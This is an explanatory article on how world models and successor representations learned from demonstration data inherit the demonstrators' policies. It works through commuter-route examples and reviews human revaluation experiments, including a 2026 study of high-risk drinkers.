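# How world models learned from demonstration data inherit the policies of the demonstrators

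## How a demonstrator's policy gets into a world model

A world model learns to predict what happens next in an environment, such as the next frame of a video, the next position of a robot arm or the next reward. Its main use is planning, in which a program uses the model to predict the results of several courses of action and picks the one with the best predicted result. Many world models learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person, an animal or another program doing a task. These recordings reflect both how the environment responds to actions and how the demonstrator chose them, and training does not automatically separate the two. A model shows policy dependence if its predictions would differ had the demonstrator behaved differently in the same environment. This matters when someone uses the model to judge an action that the demonstrator would not have taken.

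### The vocabulary, on a drive to work

A woman drives to the same office every morning while her phone records the trip. At each moment she is in some *state*, which here is her place on the road. At a fork near her home she has two possible *actions*, turning left for a bridge or right for a ring road. A *reward* is a number that scores each step. If every minute of driving scores minus one, the quickest drive has the highest total. Researchers usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

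Her *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. For example, she might turn left on six mornings in ten. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) defines the *value* of a policy as the total discounted reward an agent can expect from a given state onward if it follows that policy.

The woman is the demonstrator, and a developer could use her recordings in two ways. The first is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy directly by learning to predict her action from the state. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a cloned policy has no explicit means of improving on the behaviour it copies. The second is to fit a world model and plan with it. In model predictive control, a common method, the planner tries many action sequences in the model, carries out the first part of the best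 one, and plans again from the resulting state. Planning can in principle find a better drive than hers, but only if the model correctly predicts the results of turns she would not have made.

### Four predictors that share a name

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies at least six kinds of object called "world models", including video predictors, interactive simulators and generators of synthetic training data. It distinguishes a narrow sense, a model that predicts the consequences of chosen actions, from a broad one, any model that predicts or generates future states. A model's dependence on the demonstrators' policies is determined by what it is given and what it fills in from the recordings, and hardly by its output format. On this basis, there are four cases to distinguish.

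The one-step transition model, p(s′|s,a), gives the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s and action a. Suppose the police close the slip road to the bridge one morning in twenty and send everyone to the ring road. Then a left turn at the fork leads to the bridge with probability 0.95, no matter who is driving.

An action-free predictor, p(s′|s), leaves the action out. Video models trained on film without action labels are of this type. The two are related by a sum over the actions available in s:

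p(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) p(s′|s,a)

At the fork, the probability of the bridge is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.57. The policy enters through the 0.6, which is how often the woman turns left. If she turned left only one morning in ten, the probability would fall to 0.095, though the roads were the same. The same sum appears across the literature. Carvalho and colleagues use it to define a transition matrix specific to one policy, and Zhu remarks that action-free predictors "implicitly average over" the behaviour in their data. An early robotics paper, *What Would You Do?* (2017), includes the expert's policy in its notation. A robot that watches an expert without access to the expert's actions can observe only p(s′|s, π^E), the transitions under that expert's policy.

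A long-range predictor of future visits estimates how often an agent will pass through each state if it follows a given policy. The standard example is the successor representation, which tabulates these expected visits with a discount. Carvalho and colleagues call this a predictive *representation*, in contrast to a predictive *model* that can be run forward step by step. The representation stores certain predictions in advance, which makes it faster but less flexible. Its predictions depend on the policy at every future step. Specifying the first action does not remove this dependence, because the policy still determines the later actions, as in "turn left now, then drive as usual".

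The last case is a joint model of whole recorded trajectories, which assigns probabilities to both actions and outcomes. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the probability of a trajectory as a product of alternating policy and environment terms, which for a single step is π(a|s) p(s′|s,a). Zhu observes that a language model trained on transcripts of interactions learns both factors through next-token prediction. So a joint model holds a one-step transition model and a copy of the demonstrator's policy in the same weights. The user gets the transition model by fixing the action, and the demonstrator's policy by letting the model generate it.

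### The policy-free baseline

A one-step transition model does not depend on the demonstrator's policy if it receives the full state and the action, and its training data cover every combination of the two. Let d(s) be the share of recorded moments spent in state s, π(a|s) the demonstrator's policy, and p(s′|s,a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The triple (s, a, s′) then occurs in the recordings with frequency d(s) π(a|s) p(s′|s,a), and the pair (s, a) occurs with frequency d(s) π(a|s). Dividing the first frequency by the second cancels the policy and leaves p(s′|s,a). If the demonstrator took an action only once in a hundred visits to a state, the model would need far more recordings to estimate the action's effects precisely, but its estimate would converge to the same probabilities.

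*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) states the formal version, which uses the recorded history in place of the state and requires three conditions. First, the recorded outcome of an action must be the outcome the action would have produced had someone imposed it. Second, given the history, the demonstrator's choice must give no further information about how each action would turn out. Third, every action under consideration must have a positive probability in the recordings.

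Yu and colleagues think these conditions hold in fully instrumented simulators and in many tabletop robot setups, where the log contains everything the controller acted on. They consider this favourable case rarer than the recent literature implies. Developers increasingly train on video of people, which comes without recorded actions, so a second learned model has to infer them.

### Four ways the baseline fails

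1. The model averages over the demonstrator's actions. A model trained on dashcam film without pedal data predicts that the car slows at a certain crossing, because the driver always brakes there. An engineer who wants to see the same crossing without braking gets the same film of a slowing car.

2. The demonstrator never tried some actions. The woman has never taken the farm track behind the fork, so her recordings contain nothing about whether it floods. The model will still output a prediction for the track, extrapolated from the roads she did take.

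3. The model lacks information that the demonstrator used. The woman listens to the traffic report and turns right whenever it announces a jam on the bridge, but her phone does not record the radio. In the recordings, the bridge is always fast.

4. The planner draws its candidate actions from the demonstrator. A navigation program samples possible routes from the woman's old trips and ranks them with an accurate model. A new tunnel that would save ten minutes never reaches the ranking.

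A world model can receive the action as an input and still average over it. Where an expert nearly always does the same thing in a given state, the state alone is enough to predict what comes next, so training does little to make the model use the action input. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) write in *AnyGoal* that action-conditioned prediction can "degenerate into behavior prediction" in this way. To test for this, they held the state fixed, swapped the recorded action for others from a fixed set, and measured how far the model's internal prediction moved. Across four simulated environments, it moved less in the regions where the expert's goal dictated the behaviour. In one of these environments, Push-T, the expert has to push a block to a target, so it almost always heads towards the block when far from it. The researchers note that a small shift does not prove that a prediction is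 wrong.

Nam and colleagues also changed the goals. Avoid-T has the same agent and block as Push-T, but the agent must steer clear of the block. The Push-T recordings contain every position and movement, but rarely in the combinations that Avoid-T needs, and a model trained on them did poorly. When they gave the predictors true positions instead of images, planning on Avoid-T and the other tasks without contact held up or improved, so part of the trouble lay in how the models encoded unfamiliar pictures. Tasks that required precise contact with objects got worse even with the true state supplied, often with prediction errors ten to a thousand times larger. Data covering every combination of state and action would solve the problem in principle, but Nam and colleagues consider this unrealistic when states and actions have many dimensions.

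Besides adding noise, thin coverage can lead a model to get the direction of an action's effect wrong, even when it receives both state and action. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022) constructed an example in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*. A ball sits at height y, and a push a raises it by a, plus some noise. The recorded controller tries to hold the ball at height 62.5 and pushes by about (62.5 − y)/15. In the recordings, y is therefore close to 62.5 − 15a, and the next height, y + a, is close to 62.5 − 14a. A model can fit these data well with the rule that bigger pushes make the ball end up lower. Ordinary supervised training produced this error. When Chen and colleagues varied the push at a fixed height, the model's predicted next height fell as the push grew, although the true height rises. Their remedy gives extra training weight to the transitions on which a hypothetical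 adversarial policy would expose the model's errors, and it brought the model's responses close to the true ones.

Unlike the first three failures, the fourth can occur even with a perfect predictor. Yu proves this for a limiting case in which a controller samples a likely future from the recorded distribution and then infers which action goes with it. With ideal training, the controller chooses actions in exactly the same proportions as the recordings, so predicting the future does not change how often it chooses each action.

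### Observing an action and setting it

The third failure depends on the difference between observing that the demonstrator took an action and imposing that action from outside, which the formula p(s′|s,a) does not show. An observed action is evidence about whatever led the demonstrator to choose it, but an imposed action is not. In causal theory, imposing an action is called an *intervention* and written do(a).

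*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between observing an action and setting it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one, so every box opened in the recordings holds a prize. A model trained on these recordings without the prize's location as an input predicts a prize with certainty whichever box is opened, even when the person choosing doesn't know where the prize is and the true chance is one half. If the location is included in the input, observing and setting the action give the same prediction.

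*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule. Any information about the environment that the policy used and the model lacks is a confounder, meaning that it influenced both the action and the outcome. In the paper's everyday example, a model learns from medical records that leaving hospital makes people healthier. When the recordings include several agents, the missing information may be the agents' own plans, and models then "mistake agent choice for physical law" (*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, 2026). *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same fault in systems built from several language-model components, where a hidden factor can influence both a component's action and the result.

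*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) places the distinction within a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. Whether hard braking will avoid an accident is a question about doing, and planning needs answers to such questions. Whether braking prevented an accident yesterday is a question about imagining, and answering it takes more than a model of interventions. Yu and colleagues read "counterfactual" in the titles of world-model papers as usually referring only to doing, that is, to trying a different action from the same starting situation.

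A planner that relies on a model learned from the woman's drives to work can do worse than she does. Suppose the bridge jams on four mornings in ten and the police never close it. The drive takes 15 minutes by the bridge when it is clear and 60 when it is jammed, and the ring road always takes 30. The woman follows the radio, so every recorded crossing of the bridge took 15 minutes, and her own average is 21. A model without the radio report predicts 15 minutes for a left turn, so the planner turns left every day. Its average is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 60 = 33 minutes, which is worse than hers and worse than always taking the ring road.

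Recording the radio removes the confounder but leaves a gap in coverage, because the phone has never logged a left turn on a morning with a jam warning. More mornings of the same driving will not close that gap. Yu proves that two environments can produce identical recordings and still differ in what an untried action would do. Yu also constructs a two-action problem in which every learner limited to recordings risks a loss, while one informative trial allows a perfect choice. Here the trial would be a left turn into a reported jam, which would delay the driver by about an hour.

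## A successor representation learned from one commuter's routes

With complete enough recordings, a one-step transition model no longer depends on who was driving, but a successor representation still does, because every later turn the driver makes affects its predictions. More recordings of the same commuter only fit the representation more closely to that person's habits.

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation to help a learning program treat states as alike when similar states tend to follow them. Map coordinates are a poor guide to this similarity. For example, Vértes and Sahani (2019) note in *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* that a barrier can leave two neighbouring places with very different values.

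### The definition, in a town with six places

The successor representation is a table, M^π, with a row and a column for every state. The entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows the policy π:

M^π(s,s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

Here sₜ is the state after t steps, and 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if that state is s′ and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the trips the policy can produce. The sum starts at t = 0, so the starting state counts as visited once.

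Take a man who sets out from Home every morning. He drives to a junction called Left on 90% of mornings and to one called Right on the other 10%. From Left he goes on to the Office 90% of the time and to the Park 10% of the time. Right leads only to the Market. The trip ends at the Office, the Park or the Market. The discount factor γ is 0.9, which happens to equal two of his habits, so it gets its own column in the calculation of Home's row:

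| Place | Steps from Home | Chance that he is there | Discount | Entry in Home's row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Right | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Office | 2 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.6561 |
| Park | 2 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.0729 |
| Market | 2 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.081 |

The same method gives the other rows. Left's row has 1 for Left, 0.81 for the Office and 0.09 for the Park. Right's row has 1 for Right and 0.9 for the Market.

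For a larger town, matrix algebra does all the rows at once. It starts from the policy-weighted sum that also describes an action-free predictor:

P^π(s,s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) p(s′|s,a)

In this town a chosen road always leads to the same place, so p(s′|s,a) is 0 or 1. The entry P^π(Home, Left) is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and every fraction in P^π is one of the man's habits. Multiplying P^π by itself t times gives the chances of being in each place after t steps. Adding up the discounted chances gives a matrix version of the geometric series:

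M^π = I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + … = (I − γP^π)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Vértes and Sahani credit this closed form to Dayan, and describe the result as a "precompiled" model of the environment under a given policy. On the same roads, a driver who went to Right on nine mornings in ten would have 0.729 for the Market in Home's row instead of 0.081.

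Carvalho and colleagues start counting one step later, as does *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025), so their closed form is P^π(I − γP^π)⁻¹. Home's row then loses its initial 1, and its other entries are divided by 0.9. The policy enters in the same way.

### Learning the table from trips

A program can also learn M directly, without estimating P^π first. It uses temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction with the help of the next one instead of waiting for the trip to end. After every move from s to s′, the program changes the whole row for s:

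M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α [ 1ₛ + γM(s′,·) − M(s,·) ]

The first two terms in the bracket add up to a target for the row, estimated from this one move. The first term, 1ₛ, is a row of zeros with a 1 in column s, which counts the current visit to s. The second is the discounted predictions for the next place, and it is zero at the end of a trip because there is no next place. The learning rate α sets how far the row moves towards the target.

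Suppose α is 0.1 and the entry for Left in Home's row has reached its correct value of 0.81. On a morning when the man drives to Left, the target is 0.9, so the entry rises by 0.009. When he drives to Right, the target is 0, so the entry falls by 0.081. Nine rises cancel one fall, so the entry stays near 0.81 as long as he keeps his routine. If he changed his routine, the entry would drift to another value even though the roads were the same.

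The rule conveniently needs only a log of positions, not actions, but the finished table therefore cannot show whether the man chose a route or was forced onto it. The table would be identical whether he turned off to the Park on one morning in ten because he likes it there or because the police diverted him.

A successor representation retains an explorer's habits even when exploration brings no reward. In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) had agents with a neural-network version of the successor representation explore simulated mazes for 50 trials without rewards, then put a reward at a goal for 50 more. Agents whose exploratory trials had ended at the future goal learned fastest. In a square arena that the agents perceived as images, those whose trials had ended elsewhere initially did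 worse than agents that had not explored, but soon overtook them. Dyna-DQN, a model-based agent used for comparison, showed no such differences between kinds of exploration. The routes may not fully explain the differences, because the researchers also made the agents replay a step from the end point to itself, which strengthened the representation of that location.

### New rewards on the old roads

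The table becomes useful for decisions when someone attaches a reward r(s) to each state. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals could learn about several kinds of reward, gets the formula by rebracketing the definition of value. The value of a policy is r + γP^πr + γ²(P^π)²r + …, and taking r outside the bracket leaves the series for M^π. So

V^π = M^π r

or, for a single state, the sum of each expected number of visits times the reward for a visit.

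Now let the Park be worth 10, the Market 5 and everything else, including the Office, 0. The old table gives these values:

- V(Left) = 0.81 × 0 + 0.09 × 10 = 0.9
- V(Right) = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

A planner at Home, given which road leads to which junction, compares the two numbers and picks Right. It collects the Market's 5 two steps later, which is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 from Home. Driving to Left and then to the Park would have been worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

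The table is accurate about the man. If he drove to Left and then carried on as usual, the trip would be worth 0.9 on average from there. But at Left the planner would compare 10 with 0 and take the road to the Park. It never reaches Left, because the value it looks up at Home assumes the man's old choice at Left. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) traces the problem to a dependence between choices, where new rewards change the best action at a later state, which in turn changes the best action at an earlier one. Psychologists had already tested people on a problem with this structure, known as policy revaluation.

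The old table gives the right answer only if the man goes from Left to the Park more than half the time. If he goes there with probability q, V(Left) is 0.9 × q × 10 = 9q, which must exceed 4.5. A driver who chose by coin toss at Left would leave the planner with a tie. Learning from a random driver is therefore no general remedy, and Piray and Daw point out that for any fixed policy, one can construct a problem that defeats it. Raising the Market to 6 is enough here, because the random driver's table then gives Right 5.4 and Left 4.5, although the Park is still worth 10.

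Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same dependence in a learning agent that kept its old predictions each time they moved the goal around a grid of 100 cells. The agent predicted features instead of visits, but it had a separate feature for every state-action pair, so the format did not limit what it could learn. When the start and the goal moved by one cell, the old predictions made relearning faster. When the goal moved to another corner and the agent took random actions 30% of the time, it kept following the policy for the first corner and reached the limit of 200 steps per trip. In another run, the agent acted at random after each change of goal and then gradually less randomly. It averaged 34.5 steps, against 99.5 for a standard method that learns values directly. Old predictions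 can therefore be a good starting point when the best policy has barely changed, but they can hinder relearning after a large change.

### Recomputing the table after one round of policy improvement

Policy improvement means choosing, in each state, the action with the highest value in the current table. With the new rewards, this changes the man's policy to "always Right" at Home and "always the Park" at Left. Recomputing M with the new policy in P^π gives a different row for Left, with 0.9 for the Park and 0 for the Office.

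| | Old table | Table after one round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V(Left) | 0.9 | 9 |
| V(Right) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Choice at Home | Right | Left |
| Worth from Home, with the best choice at Left | 4.05 | 8.1 |

The improved policy still goes to Right, because both choices in that round came from the old table. Comparing Left and Right again with the recomputed table corrects the decision. Repeating these two steps, recomputing the table and choosing again, until nothing changes is called policy iteration, and it ends with an optimal policy. With more forks between Home and the Park, it may need more rounds to correct the choice at Home.

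Recomputing P^π requires p(s′|s,a), so the program must either have kept a one-step transition model alongside the table or drive the new policy. The recomputation must also use the improved policy. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated an agent that rebuilt M before every decision from its one-step model and the frequencies of its own past choices. The agent first learned routes to a reward from two starting points in a maze. The researchers then put a larger reward in a corner that those routes avoided, and started the agent there so that it would find the reward. Back at one of the old starting points, the agent headed for the smaller reward. Its knowledge of the maze was correct, but M still reflected its old choices and so predicted that it would never go to that corner.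 Changing the simulation's parameters did not correct this.

A third agent did find the larger reward. Between decisions it replayed 10,000 remembered moves, and in each replay it updated its predictions as if it would next take the best action under the current rewards. In the commuter example, replaying the drive from Home to Left would shift the predictions for that road away from the Office and towards the Park. With too little replay, the agent failed this test, as an ordinary successor representation does.

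A *default representation* needs no recomputation when the rewards at the end points change. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with the successor representation: given the transition probabilities, it yields the optimal values for any rewards at the end points. Piray and Daw, who propose that the brain stores such a table, explain that it too starts from a policy, the default, but lets the planner depart from it at a cost. The commuter's habits can serve as the default. Without discounting, and with the cost at its simplest scale, the value of Left is

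ln(0.9 × e⁰ + 0.1 × e¹⁰) ≈ 7.7

which beats Right's 5. The result is close to the Park's 10 minus a charge of ln 10, or 2.3, for taking a road that the man takes one time in ten. In simulated problems with seven choices in a row and random costs, Piray and Daw found that the method came close to the cheapest route, using a default that treated all roads equally. Some bias towards the default remains. If the Park were worth 7, the commuter's default would put Left at 4.7, below the Market's 5. Making the departure cost small enough removes the bias.

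### Searching a one-step model instead

A one-step transition model handles the new rewards with no recomputed policy. The planner lists what each road leads to, looks two steps ahead and compares three trips:

- Left, then the Office: 0.81 × 0 = 0
- Left, then the Park: 0.81 × 10 = 8.1
- Right, then the Market: 0.81 × 5 = 4.05

It picks the Park at once. How often the man went there doesn't affect the comparison, as long as the phone recorded at least one visit. He goes there on 9 mornings in 100, so the chance of recording no visits is about 15% over 20 mornings and below 1% over 50. If the recordings do miss the Park, the successor representation has a zero in the Park's column, and neither recomputation nor replay can correct it. In a town where the same turn sometimes led to different places, the model would need enough recordings to estimate the probability of each.

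The drawback of planning is the computation it takes at decision time. A choice of two roads at each of 20 successive forks makes about a million routes. A program can avoid listing them all by repeatedly updating the value of every state, but Carvalho and colleagues note that the computation in each pass grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Computing a value from a successor representation takes one multiplication per state and a sum.

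### A closed road

Now suppose roadworks close the road from Right to the Market, but the planner still has the commuter's original table. Right's row still predicts 0.9 discounted visits to the Market, so V(Right) remains 4.5. The planner drives to Right, finds the road closed and collects no reward.

With a learning rate of 0.1, that failure lowers V(Right) only to 4.05, still far above Left's 0.9, so the planner goes to Right again the next morning. Each failure lowers the value by 10%, so V(Right) drops below 0.9 only after 16 wasted trips. Meanwhile, Home's row gets worse at first. When the planner leaves Home for Right on the first morning, the learning rule copies part of Right's outdated row into Home's, raising Home's entry for the Market from 0.081 to 0.154.

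Faster learning would shorten this delay but not remove it, because a row changes only when the agent leaves that row's state. Russek and colleagues showed this by repeatedly placing an agent next to a new barrier until it learned that the way was blocked. The rows for places between the start and the barrier did not change, so the agent would still have headed for the barrier the next time it began from the start. In a one-step model, only one entry has to change. Once the model records that the road from Right no longer reaches the Market, every later search takes the closure into account. If the model averages over its whole history, that entry will also change slowly, but no other entry has to be relearned.

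The planner could instead correct P^π for the closed road and invert the matrix again, which removes the Market from every row at once. Piray and Daw caution that this is not sufficient for replanning, since the table is still based on the old policy. It is enough in the six-place town only because Left is the one useful road that remains. If a third road led from Home straight to a café worth 2, the corrected table would value the café at 2 and Left at 0.9, and the planner would choose the café even though the Park was still worth 10.

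### What the table does well

The successor representation can be used to evaluate an unchanged policy quickly and, once M is accurate, exactly. If the city charges a toll of 2 at Left, the man's expected discounted cost each morning is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, as long as he keeps to his routes. Calculating this requires no new trips, real or simulated. The drawback is storage, since M has 100 million entries for a map of 10,000 places. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) proves error bounds for temporal-difference learning that hold for a whole range of reward weights at once, so an analyst can choose the weights after seeing the data without collecting more. One of its examples is a warehouse that evaluates a fixed restocking policy under different reward weights, a case where the user wants the forecast to depend on the policy.

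The table can also improve on the demonstrator. Under the new rewards, the man's old routine is worth 0.0729 × 10 + 0.081 × 5 = 1.134 from Home, while the planner's mistaken trip to the Market is worth 4.05. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) restates a classic theorem of the mathematician Richard Bellman, which says that choosing the best action according to a policy's values yields a policy that is at least as good. If only the first action is replaced with the best one and the old policy is followed afterward, the result cannot be worse, since the old action was among the options. The same argument applies to each later action. Carvalho and colleagues accordingly call the values from an old table "a good first guess" after a change of rewards.

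The guarantee is weaker when the values are estimated. If no estimate is off by more than ε, then under Barreto and colleagues' bound the new policy can fall short of the old one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when γ is 0.9. The limit on the error has to hold for every action in every state, including actions that the demonstrator never took. The guarantee also assumes that the roads don't change. If the road to the Market is closed, the old routine is still worth 0.729 from Home because the man occasionally spends the morning in the Park, while the planner stays at the barrier and receives no reward.

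## People asked to choose after the rewards or the routes have changed

A planner that uses the commuter's old table adjusts when the Market gains in value, but it keeps driving towards a closed road. People who store this kind of map should make the same mistake. Psychologists look for it with revaluation tests, in which they teach people a small environment, change its rewards or routes somewhere beyond the starting point, and then ask them to choose at the starting point. Participants do not travel from the starting point between the change and the choice, so they cannot learn the right answer by trial and error.

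### Two sequences of pictures

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments of this type in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes the basic procedure, which has three phases:

1. Learning. Participants watch two sequences of three pictures, and each sequence ends in a different reward. Suppose that hat, tree, boat pays 10 and shoe, clock, lamp pays 1.
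2. Relearning. Participants watch shorter sequences that start from the second picture. In *reward revaluation*, the rewards swap, so that tree, boat pays 1 and clock, lamp pays 10. In *transition revaluation*, the third pictures swap and keep their rewards, so that tree, lamp pays 1 and clock, boat pays 10.
3. Choice. Participants say which of the two opening pictures they prefer, the hat or the shoe.

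In both conditions the right answer changes from the hat to the shoe. A *model-free* learner stores only one total value for each starting point, with nothing about the steps in between. It has 10 for the hat and 1 for the shoe. Neither picture appears during relearning, so these values stay the same and the learner still chooses the hat in both conditions. A planner with a one-step model follows the links from the hat to the tree to whatever now comes next, so it switches to the shoe each time.

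A learner using a successor representation adjusts to the change in rewards but not to the change in routes. Its row for the hat predicts the boat. When the boat's reward drops to 1, the hat loses its value and the learner switches to the shoe. But when the tree leads to the lamp instead, that row still predicts the boat, whose reward is still 10, so the learner stays with the hat.

Participants do nearly the same work in both conditions. In each, they have to learn from two short sequences that the tree now leads to a reward of 1 instead of 10. Tiredness or forgetfulness should therefore hurt performance in both, so neither would explain a difference between them.

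Participants who only watch pictures make no choices, so a gap would show that they store long-range predictions, but not that those predictions depend on their own habits. The second experiment therefore included *policy revaluation*, in which participants choose their own way and a new reward appears in a place they have learned to avoid. To collect it, they must change a later choice, and that change makes a different first choice best. The commuter's planner had the same problem when the Park became valuable.

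| What changes after learning | Model-free learning | Successor representation | Full planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward: a place on a familiar route pays more | Keeps the old choice | Switches | Switches |
| Transition: a later step leads somewhere else | Keeps the old choice | Keeps the old choice | Switches |
| Policy: a place the person used to avoid pays more | Keeps the old choice | Keeps the old choice | Switches |
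| Control: a new reward leaves the best route unchanged | Keeps the old choice, correctly | Keeps the old choice, correctly | Keeps the old choice, correctly |

### A stored map with corrections

The participants in the 2017 study matched none of these columns. They adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, which neither model-free learning nor planning predicts. But they also had some success with changed transitions, which a stored map alone does not allow. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, read the results as evidence for a mixture of successor representation and planning. A mixture of model-free learning and planning could not explain the difference, because both treat reward and transition changes alike.

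Partial success in a group could also mean that some people plan and others rely on the map. Kahn and Daw note that the design reveals little about differences between individuals because each participant meets each change only once.

A single person could combine the two by storing a map of predicted visits and correcting it between decisions. Russek and colleagues simulated an agent that does this through replay. They compared it with Dyna-Q, an older kind of agent that uses replay to correct stored action values instead. With enough replay, both agents passed the reward, transition and policy tests. With too little, Dyna-Q failed all three, while the agent with the map still adjusted to new rewards. The map agent is a candidate explanation for the human data because it predicts that people who replay a little between phases would do well after reward changes and less well after transition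 or policy changes.

Russek and colleagues use this to propose some experiments. A shorter rest or a distracting task before the final choice should impair the choices of people who depend on replay, but only when transitions or policies have changed. Time pressure during the final choice should impair the choices of people who search through routes at that point, but not those of people who have already replayed.

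Replay occurs in people. Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues (2020), in *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, describe it as the return of neural patterns that encode a path through the environment, both during a task and at rest. Because it was unclear how these two kinds of replay differ in what they contribute to decisions, they studied them with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, scanned people who had to combine new rewards with their knowledge of a two-step task. They concluded that replay between decisions supports planning, which makes the hybrid account more plausible. But a successor representation can adapt to many reward changes without replay, so their task does not directly test whether replay corrects an outdated map.

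Kahn and Daw count a brain-imaging study by Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, *Neural evidence for the successor representation in choice evaluation* (2021), among the evidence that people at least sometimes use long-range predictions of this sort.

### Four routes through an apartment or a bar

The largest of these experiments complicates the earlier findings. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) asked whether a successor representation underlies the habits of heavy drinkers. The 520 online participants, half of whom had high-risk drinking behaviour, either looked for hidden cash in a virtual apartment or collected drinks in a virtual bar.

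Each environment had ten places and four routes. In the learning phase, participants made 24 trips from the start, and the program chose the route for the first four so that everyone took each route once. In the relearning phase, they made nine trips that began partway along a route, where they could discover what had changed. Then they chose a route from the start five times, without finding out whether they were right. The researchers excluded anyone who did not favour the best route by the end of the learning phase, so ignorance of the original environment does not explain a failure to switch. In a control condition, a new reward did not change which route was best. Any switch there was a mistake, so the researchers used these switches to measure guessing and forgetting.

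Across all participants, the odds of switching to the new best route were about 25 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change. If 50% of people switched after a transition change, for example, an odds ratio of 25 would mean that 96% switched after a reward change. Among the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment, the ratio was about 1,190. After a transition change, this group switched no more often than people in the control condition did by mistake.

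So the low-risk drinkers showed no sign of the partial planning that the hybrid account predicts. Musial and colleagues conclude that a map corrected by replay does not fit the drinkers' behaviour. They suspect that planning took more effort here than in the smaller environments used in 2017. Participants also never found out that their old values were misleading, so they had little reason to make the effort.

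The result in the policy condition was more surprising. Based on the 2017 results, Musial and colleagues expected people to do worse there than after an ordinary reward change, but they found no significant difference, either among the low-risk drinkers in the apartment or in the whole sample. A map built from people's own choices should have failed in this condition, because it predicts almost no visits to a place they avoided. The result does not seem to be explained by participants adding the avoided route to their maps through early exploration, since the low-risk drinkers took that route on only about 1% of learning trips, and those who took it more often did not adapt better.

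The simulations gave another reason to doubt that an ordinary successor representation explains people's choices. Many of these simulated agents never learned to prefer the best route in the first place, whereas in every condition fewer than 6% of people failed to learn this. The agents also showed the expected gap between reward and transition changes only when they discounted later rewards steeply. With weak discounting, they failed every type of revaluation.

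### Slow learners and coin-toss maps

Musial and colleagues consider two explanations for why people succeed after reward and policy changes but fail after transition changes. One is that people search a one-step model correctly, but learn new rewards quickly and new transitions slowly, so the transitions in the model are out of date. In their simulations, an agent with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions reproduced the main features of the human results.

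The experiment's design gives some support to this explanation. Participants had to notice one new high reward in the reward and policy conditions, while in the transition condition they had the same nine trips to learn that all the links between the third and fourth stages had changed. The picture task is more evenly balanced, since either two rewards or two pictures are swapped, but people might still pay more attention to money than to pictures.

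Momennejad, Russek and colleagues proposed policy revaluation as the control for slow transition learning. Only a reward changes in that condition, so a planner that learns transitions slowly should pass, while a policy-dependent map should fail. If people do worse after policy revaluation than after an ordinary reward change, slow transition learning does not explain the difference. In the 2026 experiment, people did equally well after both, so the control no longer provided evidence against the slow planner.

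The other explanation is that participants used a successor representation for a different policy, one that picks at random at every fork. They could have built it during the four dictated trips, which covered each route once, and kept it while their own choices became more selective. This representation includes the avoided place, so it can reflect a new reward there. But it still stores predictions about what follows each choice, so it fails when the transitions change.

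Musial and colleagues favour a version of this account in which the map keeps only the places that matter as goals and model-free learning also influences choices. On a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, this version scored 125.8 on average and the slow planner, also combined with model-free learning, scored 130.9. They also note that people chose faster after transition changes (about 552 milliseconds) than after reward changes (599) or policy changes (616). A planner would have to search the routes every time, so it should not be quicker in one condition. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers turned to the random-policy map only after seeing the results, although they had named the slow planner beforehand as a rival explanation to rule out. A person who had not taken in the new transitions at all would also answer quickly.

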